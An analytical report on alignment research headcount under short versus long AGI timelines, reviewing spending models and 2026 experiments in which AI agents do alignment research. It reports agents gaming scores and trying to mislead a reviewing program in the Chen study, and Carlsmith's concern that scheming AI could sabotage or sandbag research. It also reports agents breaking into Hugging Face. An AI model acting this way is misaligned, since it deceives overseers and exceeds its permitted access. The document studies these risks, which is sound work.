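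A longer slowdown would require rivals to hold back too, and Axios compares their position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, argues in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that this may be too pessimistic. In his invented example, the risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. A country that expects its rival to race has a reason to race as well. But if it expects the rival to hold back, racing raises the risk of extinction from 10% to 50%, so it may well prefer to hold back too. The example isn't evidence that governments would see it this way, and Carlsmith warns that some leaders may not believe in the risk at all.

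He supports trying to slow down when safety requires it, and thinks even limited or temporary success could help. He also points out that time would still matter even if AI systems did most of the alignment research. But he worries that international restraint could concentrate power, and that restraint done badly could give authoritarian governments an advantage.

The form of a slowdown also affects which research it would help. Carlsmith criticises the most extreme proposals, which would shut down nearly all AI development indefinitely, for not addressing how alignment research would continue. Theorists could probably keep working through such a shutdown, since they need time more than new models. Researchers who experiment on advanced systems would need an exemption, or they would lose much of the time gained.

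## Models of when to spend, recruit and do research

A planner with a given budget and team still has to decide what to do first. The team could start on alignment research at once, or first train, recruit others and work out what to study. The money could pay for researchers now, or be invested to pay for more of them later. In 2014 Toby Ord wrote an essay on this choice for the Global Priorities Project, an Oxford research group. It covers work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) in general, with AI as its main example.

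### Building first, researching later

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, which means that the further off a danger is, the harder it is to see what form it will take and what would prevent it. Someone who spends ten years trying to make self-improving AI safe may find that the danger came from something else, that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway, or that regulation mattered more. They could have achieved more by starting later, with a better idea of what to work on.

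Some work is worth more when it is done early. Ord's first example is course setting, or finding out whether a field is pursuing the wrong approach and correcting it if so. Another is self-improvement, such as getting a degree or making an organisation run better, because an early gain lasts longer. Starting early also leaves more time for growth. Invested money earns returns, and an hour spent recruiting could lead to a hundred hours of other people's work, although a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

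His last reason to start early is serial depth, meaning that some of the work has to be done in sequence. He was least sure about this reason, because examples from business suggested starting only a couple of years ahead. Soares, whose toy model has 25-year chunks of work, would start far sooner.

Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, and also quite plausible that work on growth or on finding a better direction was worth ten times as much. Neither figure comes from data. The alignment field's growth gives a rough check on the second, since a field growing at 21% a year takes about twelve years to become ten times as large and grows by a factor of 1.8 in three years.

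He advised putting more effort into course setting, self-improvement and growth over the following decade, and more into direct research in the decades after that. He based this on a survey in which 174 experts gave a median date of 2040 for roughly human-level AI and a subgroup of leading researchers gave 2050, which left 25 to 35 years. He made exceptions for early research that would show whether a risk was real, earn academic respect or keep supporters interested.

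The decade of building ended in 2024, so by Ord's schedule, someone who now expects AGI in 2046, in the middle of his original range, should already be moving people into direct research. Whether the field did enough building in that decade is a separate question. When the Effective Altruism Forum featured the essay again in 2026, one reader complained that people and money had repeatedly been drawn away from good sources of growth.

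### Ord's reasoning with three years left

Preparation has to pay for itself in the time that remains. If it takes s years out of a usable window of T years, it must raise the value of the remaining work by at least:

gain needed = s ÷ (T − s)

The table again sets aside a year for adoption, leaving two usable years in the short window and nineteen in the long one.

| Time spent preparing | Gain needed with two usable years | Gain needed with nineteen usable years |
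|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 14% | 1.3% |
| 1 year | 100% | 5.6% |
| 2 years | impossible | 12% |

In the short window, a year of study is worthwhile only if it at least doubles a researcher's output. Three months spent choosing a better problem has to produce a gain of only 14%, which seems achievable for anyone unsure that their current project matters. Quick course setting therefore still makes sense with three years left.

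If AGI is only about two years away, recruiting and investing mostly do not pay off in time. New recruits take two years to train, so they would come too late, and money invested at 5% a year would gain only 10%. Hiring people who are already trained could still help.

Nearsightedness is also less of a problem, because the systems that matter in 2029 will probably resemble today's more closely than those of 2040 will resemble anything researchers could study in 2014. The "couple of years" that Ord allowed for serial work is now all the usable time there is. His own reasoning therefore leads to the opposite advice, that people who can already do alignment research should do it now, and people who can't should train only if it takes a few months.

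### A funder deciding how fast to spend

Ord hoped that someone would put numbers on these effects. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) does so for a hypothetical funder who controls all the money set aside for reducing risks from AI. Each year the funder can save, spend on research or spend on influence. The stock of research includes knowledge, skilled researchers and safe models that the funder controls. Influence is the ability to affect how developers build AGI, through personal connections or policy.

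With Cook's default inputs, the equations for money and research are:

change in money per year = return on savings − spending on research − spending on influence

change in research per year = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

The 3% allows for research that becomes irrelevant as AI changes. Influence follows a similar equation with steeper diminishing returns (an exponent of 0.2). It loses value much faster, halving in 2.8 years, and becomes more expensive as other groups compete for it.

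Research and influence together determine how prepared the world is. The chance of a good outcome is an S-shaped function of preparedness, so extra preparation helps little when the situation is hopeless or nearly safe, and most in between. The funder chooses the spending schedule that gives the largest value of:

∫ p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−dt) dt

Here p(t) is the probability density of AGI arriving at time t, and Q(t) is the chance of success if it arrives then. The discount rate d, set at 2% a year, accounts for the risk of other disasters that would make the work useless.

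The exponent of 0.3 means that doubling a year's research spending produces only 23% more research. Spreading a fixed sum evenly over ten years produces five times as much research as spending it in one (10^0.7), ignoring interest and research that goes out of date. If the number of researchers is proportional to spending, this is the earlier λ formula with λ = 0.3. Doing twenty years' work in three would then take about 560 times as many people, so a funder who believed this would never plan on a last-minute surge.

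The table gives the best average share of the funder's capital to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. "Easy", "medium" and "hard" mean a 25%, 10% and 4% chance of success if AGI had arrived in 2022. Preparation also improves the chance of success less as difficulty rises. The figures are approximate, and the text gives slightly different ones in places.

| Difficulty | Median AGI date 2030 | Median AGI date 2040 | Median AGI date 2050 |
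|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

These rates are the basis for the conclusion that funders should spend at least 5% a year, and in some cases up to 35%. Cook and Corlouer estimated that funders actually spent at most 3% in 2022. The optimal schedules allocate about half the money to research and half to influence.

The hard row changes most with the date, probably because of the S-shaped curve. A funder with decades left can save until it has enough money to reach the steep part of the curve, while one who expects AGI by 2030 has no time to save. At medium difficulty, the best schedule improves the discounted chance of success over spending a constant 4% a year by 39% in relative terms if the median AGI date is 2030, and by 12% if it is 2050.

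None of the three dates matches the short window. In 2022, a 2030 median was eight years away, and a 2040 median was eighteen years away, close to the long window. A three-year median should raise the spending rate above the one in the 2030 column, since money left over when AGI arrives does not advance the funder's goal.

If a researcher costs $250,000 a year (an invented figure) and the funder has the default capital of $4 billion, half of the optimal first-year spending at medium difficulty would pay for about 2,400 researchers with a median AGI date of 2030 and 960 with a median of 2040. These numbers assume that the funder spends at the decade's average rate in the first year. The first is 2.5 times the second, close to the 2.25 that would result from spreading the same money evenly over eight years instead of eighteen. The funder could not actually employ 2,400 researchers at once,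 because researchers take time to train and mentors are scarce, and the equations ignore both limits.

### A warning shortly before AGI

Cook and Corlouer also modelled a "fire alarm", a point at which everyone knows that AGI is close and the funder can spend some of the remaining money quickly. Spending 10% of that money over six months raised the chance of success by 36%, and spending 20% over a year raised it by 56%. The alarm also increased the best rate of spending before it went off, which surprised them.

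These gains may be wrong. A reader who had worked on similar models pointed out that the value of spending after the alarm depended on whether the equations measured money in millions or billions. A sum of $500 million is 500 in millions and 0.5 in billions. A smaller exponent, which should represent worse returns, lowers the result for 500 but raises it for 0.5. The reader thought mistakes like this made the numerical conclusions unreliable in general. Cook replied that this error did not affect the main results, which assumed no spending after an alarm.

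Their assumptions about the alarm period are still useful for thinking about headcount. They expected only a few highly skilled researchers, perhaps inside the leading company, to have the necessary access. Cook guessed that doubling research funding in that period would increase these researchers' output by less than 4%.

### When to stop recruiting and start working

A second model by Cook and Corlouer is closer to the choice between recruitment and research. It has a single stock of capacity that can grow, such as people, skills and trust. The field can let this capacity grow or "crunch", which means using some of it up on direct work that helps immediately but soon goes out of date. If the median AGI date is 2030, the best plan is to crunch 5–10% of capacity a year. If the median is 2040 or 2050, it is to crunch at most around 3%.

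In every case, the heaviest crunching comes after the modal date, when AGI is most likely to arrive. One reader found this so counterintuitive that they asked whether it refuted the model. Cook and Corlouer attribute the result to capacity growing faster than the probability of AGI falls. Capacity growth starts at 40% a year and slows to 20%, so an extra year of recruiting can be worth the risk.

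The shape of the forecast also matters. It is a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates. With a median of 2040 and a 75% chance of AGI by 2060, the curve peaks in about 2027, but 87% of the probability falls after that. Someone who believes the whole forecast can therefore reasonably keep building capacity after 2027. If AGI did arrive in 2027, though, this approach would be a disaster, because the field would have used only a few per cent of its capacity a year on direct work.

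### The value of knowing the date

Cook (2022), in *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule*, estimated how much a funder gains by learning which of two forecasts is right, a short one with a median of 2027 or a medium one with a median of 2039. The 2027 median was then between four and five years away, the closest any of these cases comes to the short window.

If a funder who was almost certain of the medium forecast became almost certain of the short one, changing the spending plan to match would raise the chance of success by 35% in the main model and 45% in the model with crunching. Moving from the short forecast to the medium one would raise it by 20% and 18%, respectively. These are proportional gains too, so a 35% gain would take a 20% chance of success to 27%.

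It is less clear which mistake is worse. When discussing his full results, Cook wrote that the largest gains go to people who are confident in short timelines and wrong, the reverse of what he wrote in his summary. He was also less confident in this work than in the original spending rates.

A funder whose confidence in one forecast changed by less than ten percentage points had almost nothing to gain from a new plan, and a funder whose confidence was near 50% could change it by more without much effect. More research into timelines is therefore most useful to planners who are nearly certain and might be wrong.

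### Deciding once a decade

A simpler model by another researcher gives much lower spending rates. In this model, the funder decides once per decade how much to spend on safety research and invests the rest, and nobody knows how much research AGI will require. If enough research has been done when AGI arrives, the funder gets some benefit from the money that is left; otherwise, everyone dies.

With a median date of 2050, the best spending rate peaks at about 3% of capital a year. With a median a century away, the funder spends nothing for fifty years and then about 1% a year. With a median ten years away, the rate is 5% a year for the first decade, compared with the 25–35% that Cook and Corlouer found for a median eight years away.

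Much of the gap may arise because the funder in this model values leftover money, while Cook and Corlouer's does not. In an earlier draft that counted only survival, the best plan spent a much larger share of the money each decade, and sometimes all of it at once.

The same researcher adapted the model to people. Suppose the field has 1% of the labour it needs, recruiting increases its labour by 20% a year, and the median date for AGI is 2050. The best plan in the model is to only recruit until 2050, then put about 30% of each decade's labour into research. The best plan still began with three decades of pure recruitment when researchers could keep working for years, with 3% leaving annually. If AGI came during those decades, the field would have done no research. The model also uses ten-year steps, so it can't represent a three-year window.

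In both models, the funder spends faster when AGI is nearer, but the spending rates differ by a factor of five or more. The models are mainly useful for showing which assumptions produce which plan. For example, someone who rejects the 100% recruitment plan has to reject at least one input, such as the 20% growth rate or the claim that the field has only 1% of what it needs.

### Inputs from 2022

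Cook and Corlouer's main model has about 40 inputs. Cook chose the default values, which Corlouer did not necessarily endorse. Cook said he had thought about each for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". His 90% range for the research exponent runs from 0.1 to 0.6. Doubling the research budget adds 7% to the year's research at the low end of that range and 52% at the high end.

In November 2022 he varied nearly all the inputs at once. The best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change in 2030, the best plan was about 8% until then and 6% afterwards. He used few samples and called the results preliminary. They still support spending more than 3% a year, but the best rates are far below 35%.

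Some of the defaults are now badly out of date. The $4 billion came from an estimate of the money available to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. More than half of the money available to the movement was the $17 billion fortune of Sam Bankman-Fried, whose company FTX collapsed weeks after the model appeared. In the model, halving the starting money reduces the chance of success from 32% to 22%. Metaculus's median date for AGI has also moved from 2040 to 2032 since the model appeared.

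The assumption of a single funder also fits less well now that AI companies employ many alignment researchers themselves. Cook and Corlouer thought their model's biggest weakness was leaving out research funded by others, especially for long timelines. They also assumed that spending can't delay AGI and that better AI doesn't speed up safety research, though users can adjust the inputs to allow for some of these effects.

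One reader suspected that funders in 2022 were already paying for every project that looked worthwhile. If so, spending faster would only have funded bad projects. The current surplus of fellowship graduates suggests that more money could now fund more research, if there are people to supervise it.

### Faster progress once the system exists

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks how long to wait before launching AGI. He considers only the interests of people alive today. A successful launch would, he assumes, cut death rates to those of healthy 20-year-olds, for a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Waiting gives researchers time to reduce the risk of catastrophe, but people die in the meantime. In his simplest version that allows for safety progress, the best wait is:

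wait = (1 ÷ r) × ln[p × (m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

The initial risk of catastrophe is p, and research reduces it at a continuous rate r. The annual death rate is m₀ (1 in 40) before AGI and m₁ (1 in 1,400) after a successful launch.

With an initial risk of 50% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait before launch is 9.4 years, and the remaining risk at launch is 19%. If doubling the number of researchers doubled that rate, the wait would fall to 7.5 years and the risk to 10%. On this model, a larger field would therefore lead people to launch sooner and more safely.

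Bostrom then drops the assumption of steady progress. Before AGI exists, in what he calls Phase 1, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which methods will carry over to AGI. Once developers have a system capable of AGI but have not deployed it, researchers can test that system and use it in their work. He expects this to bring a "safety windfall" that fades as they solve the easier problems.

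The tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* assume a rate at which risk falls in each phase. In Phase 1 it falls by 5% or 10% a year. It then falls by 70% a year for 0.3 years (Phase 2a), 25% a year for one year (2b), 5% or 10% a year for five years (2c), and 2% a year from then on (2d). Phases 2a and 2b together last about sixteen months and remove 48% of the remaining risk. Removing as much in Phase 1 would take 12.7 years at 5% a year or 6.2 years at 10%.

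The next table applies these rates to the two windows, starting from an arbitrary risk of 50%.

| Phase 1 | Risk when AGI becomes possible | Risk after a sixteen-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 3 years at 5% a year | 43% | 22% |
| 3 years at 10% a year | 36% | 19% |
| 20 years at 5% a year | 18% | 9% |
| 20 years at 10% a year | 6% | 3% |

Without a pause, research would have to go faster during Phase 1 to get the risk as low as a pause would by the time AGI becomes possible. If Phase 1 lasts three years, research would have to go 5.2 times as fast at the 5% rate, or 3.1 times as fast at the 10% rate. If it lasts twenty years, those figures fall to 1.6 and 1.3.

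Bostrom does not link his rates to the number of researchers. If they describe the roughly 760 people expected at the end of 2026, and progress is proportional to headcount, replacing the pause in the short window would take about 2,300 to 4,000 people. If progress instead grows with the square root of headcount (λ = 0.5), it would take 7,100 to 21,000. With the sixteen-month pause, the field would make the same progress with the people it already has.

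At these rates, even a short pause would reduce risk substantially. Ninety days of Phase 2a would cut the remaining risk by 26%, compared with 1–3% for ninety days before AGI. Amodei's proposed waiting period is also about ninety days, though it is not specific to AGI.

How long a pause should last depends heavily on whose interests count. In the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, several readers objected that people alive today also care about future generations and humanity's survival. Bostrom replied that he would not argue that it is correct to count only existing people's interests, but thought the implications of that view were worth working out. Someone who gives weight to future generations would accept a longer wait. This dispute does not affect the idea of a windfall, which is about how research progresses.

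The windfall is an assumption, and it may be wrong. Researchers would need a system they could study safely, and whose behaviour in tests helped predict its behaviour after deployment. If the system was misaligned and hid it, its help with safety research could make matters worse. Lifland and colleagues also expect danger to begin with the Superhuman AI Researcher, so the pause might have to come before AGI.

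If Bostrom is right, the field needs fewer researchers in the years before AGI than the earlier calculations suggest, but it needs many of them ready as soon as a capable system appears. Phase 2a lasts less than four months, which is too short to train researchers and sometimes too short to hire them. They would have to be employed already, with access to the system and enough computing power to study it.

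## Experiments with AI systems doing alignment research

Most of the estimates so far include only human researchers. An AI system that could do alignment research as well as a person would change those estimates more than any plausible hiring drive, because with enough chips its developer could run thousands of copies without training each one.

Suppose AI systems do as much alignment research as 10,000 people for the last six months in which the work is still useful (both numbers are invented). They would supply 5,000 researcher-years, about twice the 2,400 that the field at its 2025 size would supply in three years. If alignment took 6,000 researcher-years, the figure invented earlier, people would have to supply only 1,000, which about 333 people could do in three years.

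The copies' speed matters as well as their number. No number of copies working at human speed could finish five years of serial work in six months. A thousand copies working ten times as fast would supply the same 5,000 researcher-years in that time, and each could finish five years of serial work unless it had to wait for slow experiments.

### Problems with a score

Anthropic and its research fellows published several experiments in 2026 in which AI agents did alignment research. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes an agent that reduces faults such as political bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) with very little human help. Anthropic reports that other agents outperformed human researchers at finding ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

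The most detailed study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, came out in August. It covers ten failures, including deception, sycophancy and power seeking, that researchers can already measure with public tests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research, write up a training method before seeing any results, and use it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program then scored the model and posted the result for the other agents to build on.

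On each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − starting score) ÷ (perfect score − starting score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this fraction over three to five tests. A method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on even one of the tests, so an agent could not score well by excelling at a single test. For each failure, Chen and colleagues also withheld one test from the agents, and they rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's other abilities.

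For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on the hidden test. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in technical AI safety spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the ten failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human researchers closed 20%.

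The contest favored the agents, which scored about 150 methods per failure and kept the best, while the people could not test an idea and revise it. Picking the best of 150 noisy scores also overstates how good the winning method is. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the check on other abilities, which suggests that one untested proposal is a poor measure of what a researcher can do.

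That check was also fairly weak. The models' scores for following instructions fell after training on all ten failures, by as much as 12 points, but the check could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points.

The cost difference is large even if the agents' lead is exaggerated. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a human researcher. At 2,000 hours a year, 5,000 researcher-years would cost $40 million at the agents' rate and $1.5 billion at the human rate. These totals exclude the cost of chips for experiments.

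Chen and colleagues found that human ideas did not help the agents either. The agents did about equally well in 30 runs that started from a researcher's idea and 30 in which they chose their own direction. But people had already chosen the failures and checked the tests, which is a large part of research.

In a smaller trial closer to the situation before AGI, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, that version scored 65% on simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. The released Opus 4.8, which had all of Anthropic's alignment training, scored 72%.

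Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods for cheating, mostly because an agent had trained the same model again to get a higher score by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to mislead the program that reviewed its proposals. None of the 39 became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

### Problems without one

Agents running the same model did much worse when nobody gave them a score to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data no longer resembles its training data. For each question, an agent had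 six days, $3,000 of model use and chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. But the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' judgement was much weaker than their engineering. They began with hypotheses much like the authors' own, then dropped them after small, weak tests. One planned to explore for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the flaws that the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

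Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. Two questions are still a very small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The result also describes models from mid-2026, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer ones. Before the experiment, nine of eleven collaborators expected the agents to get stuck on engineering errors, so even people who study these systems can underestimate them.

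The two studies used different software around the model, but the kind of task is probably the main reason for the gap. When a task is scored, an agent can use the score to decide whether to keep going, and it can try hundreds of methods with little effort. On an open question, it has to judge for itself whether it has found an answer. Counting today's agents as researchers may therefore be reasonable for problems with good tests, but not for alignment as a whole.

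### The share of research that AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how much AI contributes to their own research. Anthropic rates tasks on a six-level scale developed by Epoch AI. At the fourth level, AI does large pieces of work under close direction. At the fifth, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj's *AI is now building AI* cites Anthropic figures showing that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at the fourth level or higher, and none was fully autonomous.

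An obvious weakness of the measurement is that Claude did the rating. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its July records and grouped them into 542 categories. One set of Claude models studied how staff did the tasks, and another judged the level of automation. Anthropic's earlier evidence also had problems. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a survey of Anthropic's staff and found that it provided little information about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

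OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in the company's research organisation. The company says it now has an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting a few days under human direction, and it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning makes up very little of what the agents produce, and people still set the research priorities.

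None of these figures gives the speed-up in research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and did not help with the rest, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the part of a job you cannot speed up limits the whole:

maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ share of the work that people must still do

If people must do a tenth of the work, research can go at most ten times as fast, however many copies of an AI help. Anthropic already has this problem because people review code more slowly than Claude writes it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports the company's August statement that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast. METR's November estimate was a little higher, with progress about twice as fast as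 in earlier years.

These figures cover all AI research, most of it aimed at making models more capable. In one week of July, safety work received about 6% of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research, and about 12% of what it used for AI-driven research. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working at the company at any time in August. If 12% of them worked on safety, in line with the share of computing power for AI-driven research, that would be about 3,600 agents, several times the number of people in the field. Anthropic warns that computing power is an imperfect guide to effort, since some safety research needs little of it. The estimate of 3,600 also counts every agent equally, including those doing small tasks for a person.

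### Carlsmith's case for automation

In 2025, before most of these experiments, Carlsmith argued that people should try extremely hard to automate alignment research. He reasoned that making superintelligence safe may take a huge amount of work, which must happen quickly if AI is speeding up its own development. Human researchers are too slow and too few to do this, he argued, unless the problem turns out to be easy or somebody slows AI development.

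He thinks people should first build an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI that safely does every kind of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. People usually judge the difficulty by asking how hard it would be for humans alone to work out how to align a superintelligence, which he thinks is the wrong question. Building an alignment MVP cannot be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, because an aligned superintelligence would itself qualify, and it may well be much easier.

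If he is right, the number of human researchers needed depends only on the work people must do before AI can do the rest. Suppose alignment takes 10,000 researcher-years in total, and people need to do only the first 2,000. Starting from its 2025 size, the field could do that within three years if it kept growing. AI systems equal to 10,000 researchers would then need almost ten months to do the other 8,000. The plan works only if those ten months are available and the AI's research is good.

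Carlsmith worries most about whether anyone could tell good research from bad. Some alignment research tries to improve a number, as in the study by Chen and colleagues. Some is more like ordinary science, where people interpret experiments and use the results to make further predictions, and Kirgis and colleagues tested something close to this. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating both kinds, because scientists have a good record of judging experimental work and companies have strong commercial reasons to automate it.

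He is less confident about conceptual research, which includes working out what a new kind of danger would look like or whether a plan for aligning superintelligence makes sense. Experiments and proofs often cannot settle these questions in time, so people can only think and argue about them, and such disagreements can last a long time, as they do in philosophy. Neither experiment tested this kind of work. Soares expects it to take the longest, so a short timeline would hurt it most, and AI may help with it least.

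Carlsmith proposes automating experimental research first and using it to improve how other alignment work is checked. AI systems could run large numbers of experiments on how to supervise other AIs, or study what happens inside the models whose conceptual work people want to trust. He is cautiously optimistic that an alignment MVP would not need major conceptual advances that nobody could test. If it did, people might have to make those advances first, and automation might not greatly reduce the number of human researchers needed.

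He lists several other ways to fail:

- The AI might be scheming, or secretly pursuing its own aims, and sabotage the research or deliberately do it badly.
- The field is young, so there may be too few good examples to train an AI researcher on and too few experts to give it feedback.
- Companies might not put enough staff or computing power into making AI good at alignment research.
- Even a trustworthy AI researcher might arrive too late to do enough.

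### Mistakes that copies share

Automated research could mislead people even if the AI is not trying to. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI helps to show that the next is safe, ending in an overall estimate of the chance that the new system is not scheming. This estimate depends on tasks that people are bad at judging, such as deciding whether good behaviour in a test is evidence of how a system will behave in the real world. If people train AI on their own flawed judgements, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones they miss. In most sciences later work would expose these mistakes, but here a company might deploy a dangerous system first.

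Thousands of copies also provide much less independent checking than thousands of people might, since they share the same training. A standard formula in statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If n judges make errors with a correlation of ρ (rho) between each pair, averaging their answers is as reliable as averaging this many independent ones:

effective number of judges = n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

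If the errors of 10,000 copies of an AI system had a hypothetical correlation of only 0.1, their combined judgment would be about as reliable as that of ten independent judges. People share biases too, but copies that could run as many experiments as 10,000 people might still add very little to a decision about whether a system is safe. Working in teams may cause further problems, as Anthropic found that teams of agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than single agents.

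### If AI will do most of the work

A more optimistic view is that the number of people working on alignment before AGI hardly matters. Fortune (2026) reports that some people think self-improving AI could produce a breakthrough in AI safety. If so, a few thousand extra human researcher-years would make little difference, because AI could exceed the human total in months. The finding that agents did just as well without human ideas somewhat supports this view.

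Using AI for alignment research works only if the AI is trustworthy enough, which depends partly on what people do beforehand. Suppose AI could supply 50,000 researcher-years, but only if its developers can tell good alignment research from bad. A hundred people working for three years would supply 300 researcher-years. If they also raised the chance of being able to use the AI's work by one percentage point, that would add another 500 researcher-years on average. OpenAI hopes automated researchers will help solve alignment, but says it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to aligned, fully self-improving AI.

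So the optimistic view is a good argument against hiring people only to do more routine work, but a weak one against hiring people who can make research by AI systems more reliable. Even Carlsmith's plan needs examples and feedback from human experts, and a very small field can supply little of either.

### Months of help or years of it

How much AI contributes to alignment research depends on how long it is both capable and safe to use, which may have little to do with how far away AGI is. Carlsmith expects AI to be able to do research at the level of top experts for at least some time before anyone loses control of it. This period might last weeks or months in a fast takeoff and years in a slow one.

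The table shows how much AI systems equal to 10,000 researchers would supply, as a multiple of the human totals calculated earlier. All figures are illustrative.

| Useful AI labour | Researcher-years from AI | Compared with people over 3 years, growing field | Compared with people over 20 years, constant field | Compared with people over 20 years, growing field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 833 | 0.3 times | 0.07 times | 0.006 times |
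| 6 months | 5,000 | 2.1 times | 0.4 times | 0.04 times |
| 2 years | 20,000 | 8.3 times | 1.7 times | 0.14 times |
| 5 years | 50,000 | too long for the window | 4.2 times | 0.36 times |

Six months of AI labour would greatly increase the three-year total, but would add only 4% to the twenty-year total if the number of human researchers kept growing. By the 2040s, however, companies might be able to run far more than 10,000 copies. A million copies would supply 500,000 researcher-years in six months.

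A short period of AI help is also harder to use well. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of methods because each took about 30 minutes to train, but they warn that harder failures may appear only after a model has worked on a task for days. If each experiment took five days, researchers could run only about 36 in a row in six months. They could run many at once, but people would still need time to interpret each round before choosing the next.

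A short window may be easier in one respect. Carlsmith thought the models of 2025 were quite unlikely to be scheming, and he expected the first AI researchers to resemble them if AGI came soon. This is less reassuring now, because OpenAI's agents have since broken into Hugging Face. Still, human researchers in a short window can practise now on systems like the ones they would have to trust, while those in a twenty-year window probably cannot.

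Takeoff could be fast even if AGI is two decades away. If AGI arrives in 2046 and AI becomes a good alignment researcher only a few weeks earlier, people will have to do nearly all the work, though they will have had twenty years to do it. If AI can help for several years before AGI, people can check its early results before relying on it for more. If AGI is only a few years away and takeoff is fast, they will have little time to do the work themselves or to check the AI's.

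### The people needed beforehand

The number of people needed alongside AI depends mainly on how long they take to check its work. Kirgis and colleagues say that reviewing papers in depth takes experts days. If 10,000 AI researchers each completed a project every six working days and experts reviewed every project, the experts would have about 1,700 new projects to review each working day.

| Expert time per project | Experts needed |
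|---|---|
| 2 days | 3,333 |
| Half a day | 833 |
| 1 hour | 208 |

If each project took two days of an expert's time, the work would require more than four times as many experts as there are people in the field today. OpenAI's current ratio of agent time to human time would imply a similar number, about 3,200. According to The Decoder, Anthropic has outlined a future in which 100 people do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000, but those people would have to check the work very quickly or check only a sample of it.

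It is already normal for people to review only a sample of AI agents' work. Anthropic's monitoring system flags about 100,000 records of that work each week, and people see only around 50. Someone has to decide which records are worth a person's time, divide the remaining work among thousands of agents, and notice when many agents are making the same mistake. Running a large automated programme is a distinct skill, and people can start learning it now with systems that still need frequent correction.

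People also have to pose the problems. Chen and colleagues found that improving a model's score on a single test did not fix the underlying fault, so their agents needed several varied tests for each failure. Before accepting a test, the researchers read about 25 questions from it and 25 model answers. An automated researcher can make little progress on a failure that nobody has noticed or worked out how to measure. *When AI builds itself*, from Anthropic, describes a similar progression among the company's employees, in which the most senior decide which problems are worth working on.

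The skill left to humans is judging results, and inexperienced people may be bad at it. In interviews with MATS, organisations said that senior engineers got much more out of AI tools than junior engineers, who often accepted poor code without question. They expected to need fewer juniors for routine technical work within two to five years. AI could therefore reduce the number of people needed while worsening the shortage of experienced researchers.

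If AGI is three years away, most of these people would already have to be experienced. Twenty years is long enough to train them, but beginners usually develop judgement by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. Employers may have to keep giving beginners some of that work even when an AI agent would be cheaper.

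## Which window length to plan for when nobody knows it

A planner who cannot tell whether AGI is three years away or twenty still has to choose which possibility to work towards. That choice depends partly on probability and partly on *leverage*, which is how much a given effort improves the outcome if a particular window length turns out to be the true one. The two multiply:

expected value of effort aimed at a window = probability of that window × leverage in it

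Suppose someone gives the short window a 20% chance and the long one 80%. Aiming at the short window is still better if the same effort does more than four times as much good there. So two people with the same forecast can reasonably make different plans if only one of them has skills that matter soon.

### Reasons to favour the short window

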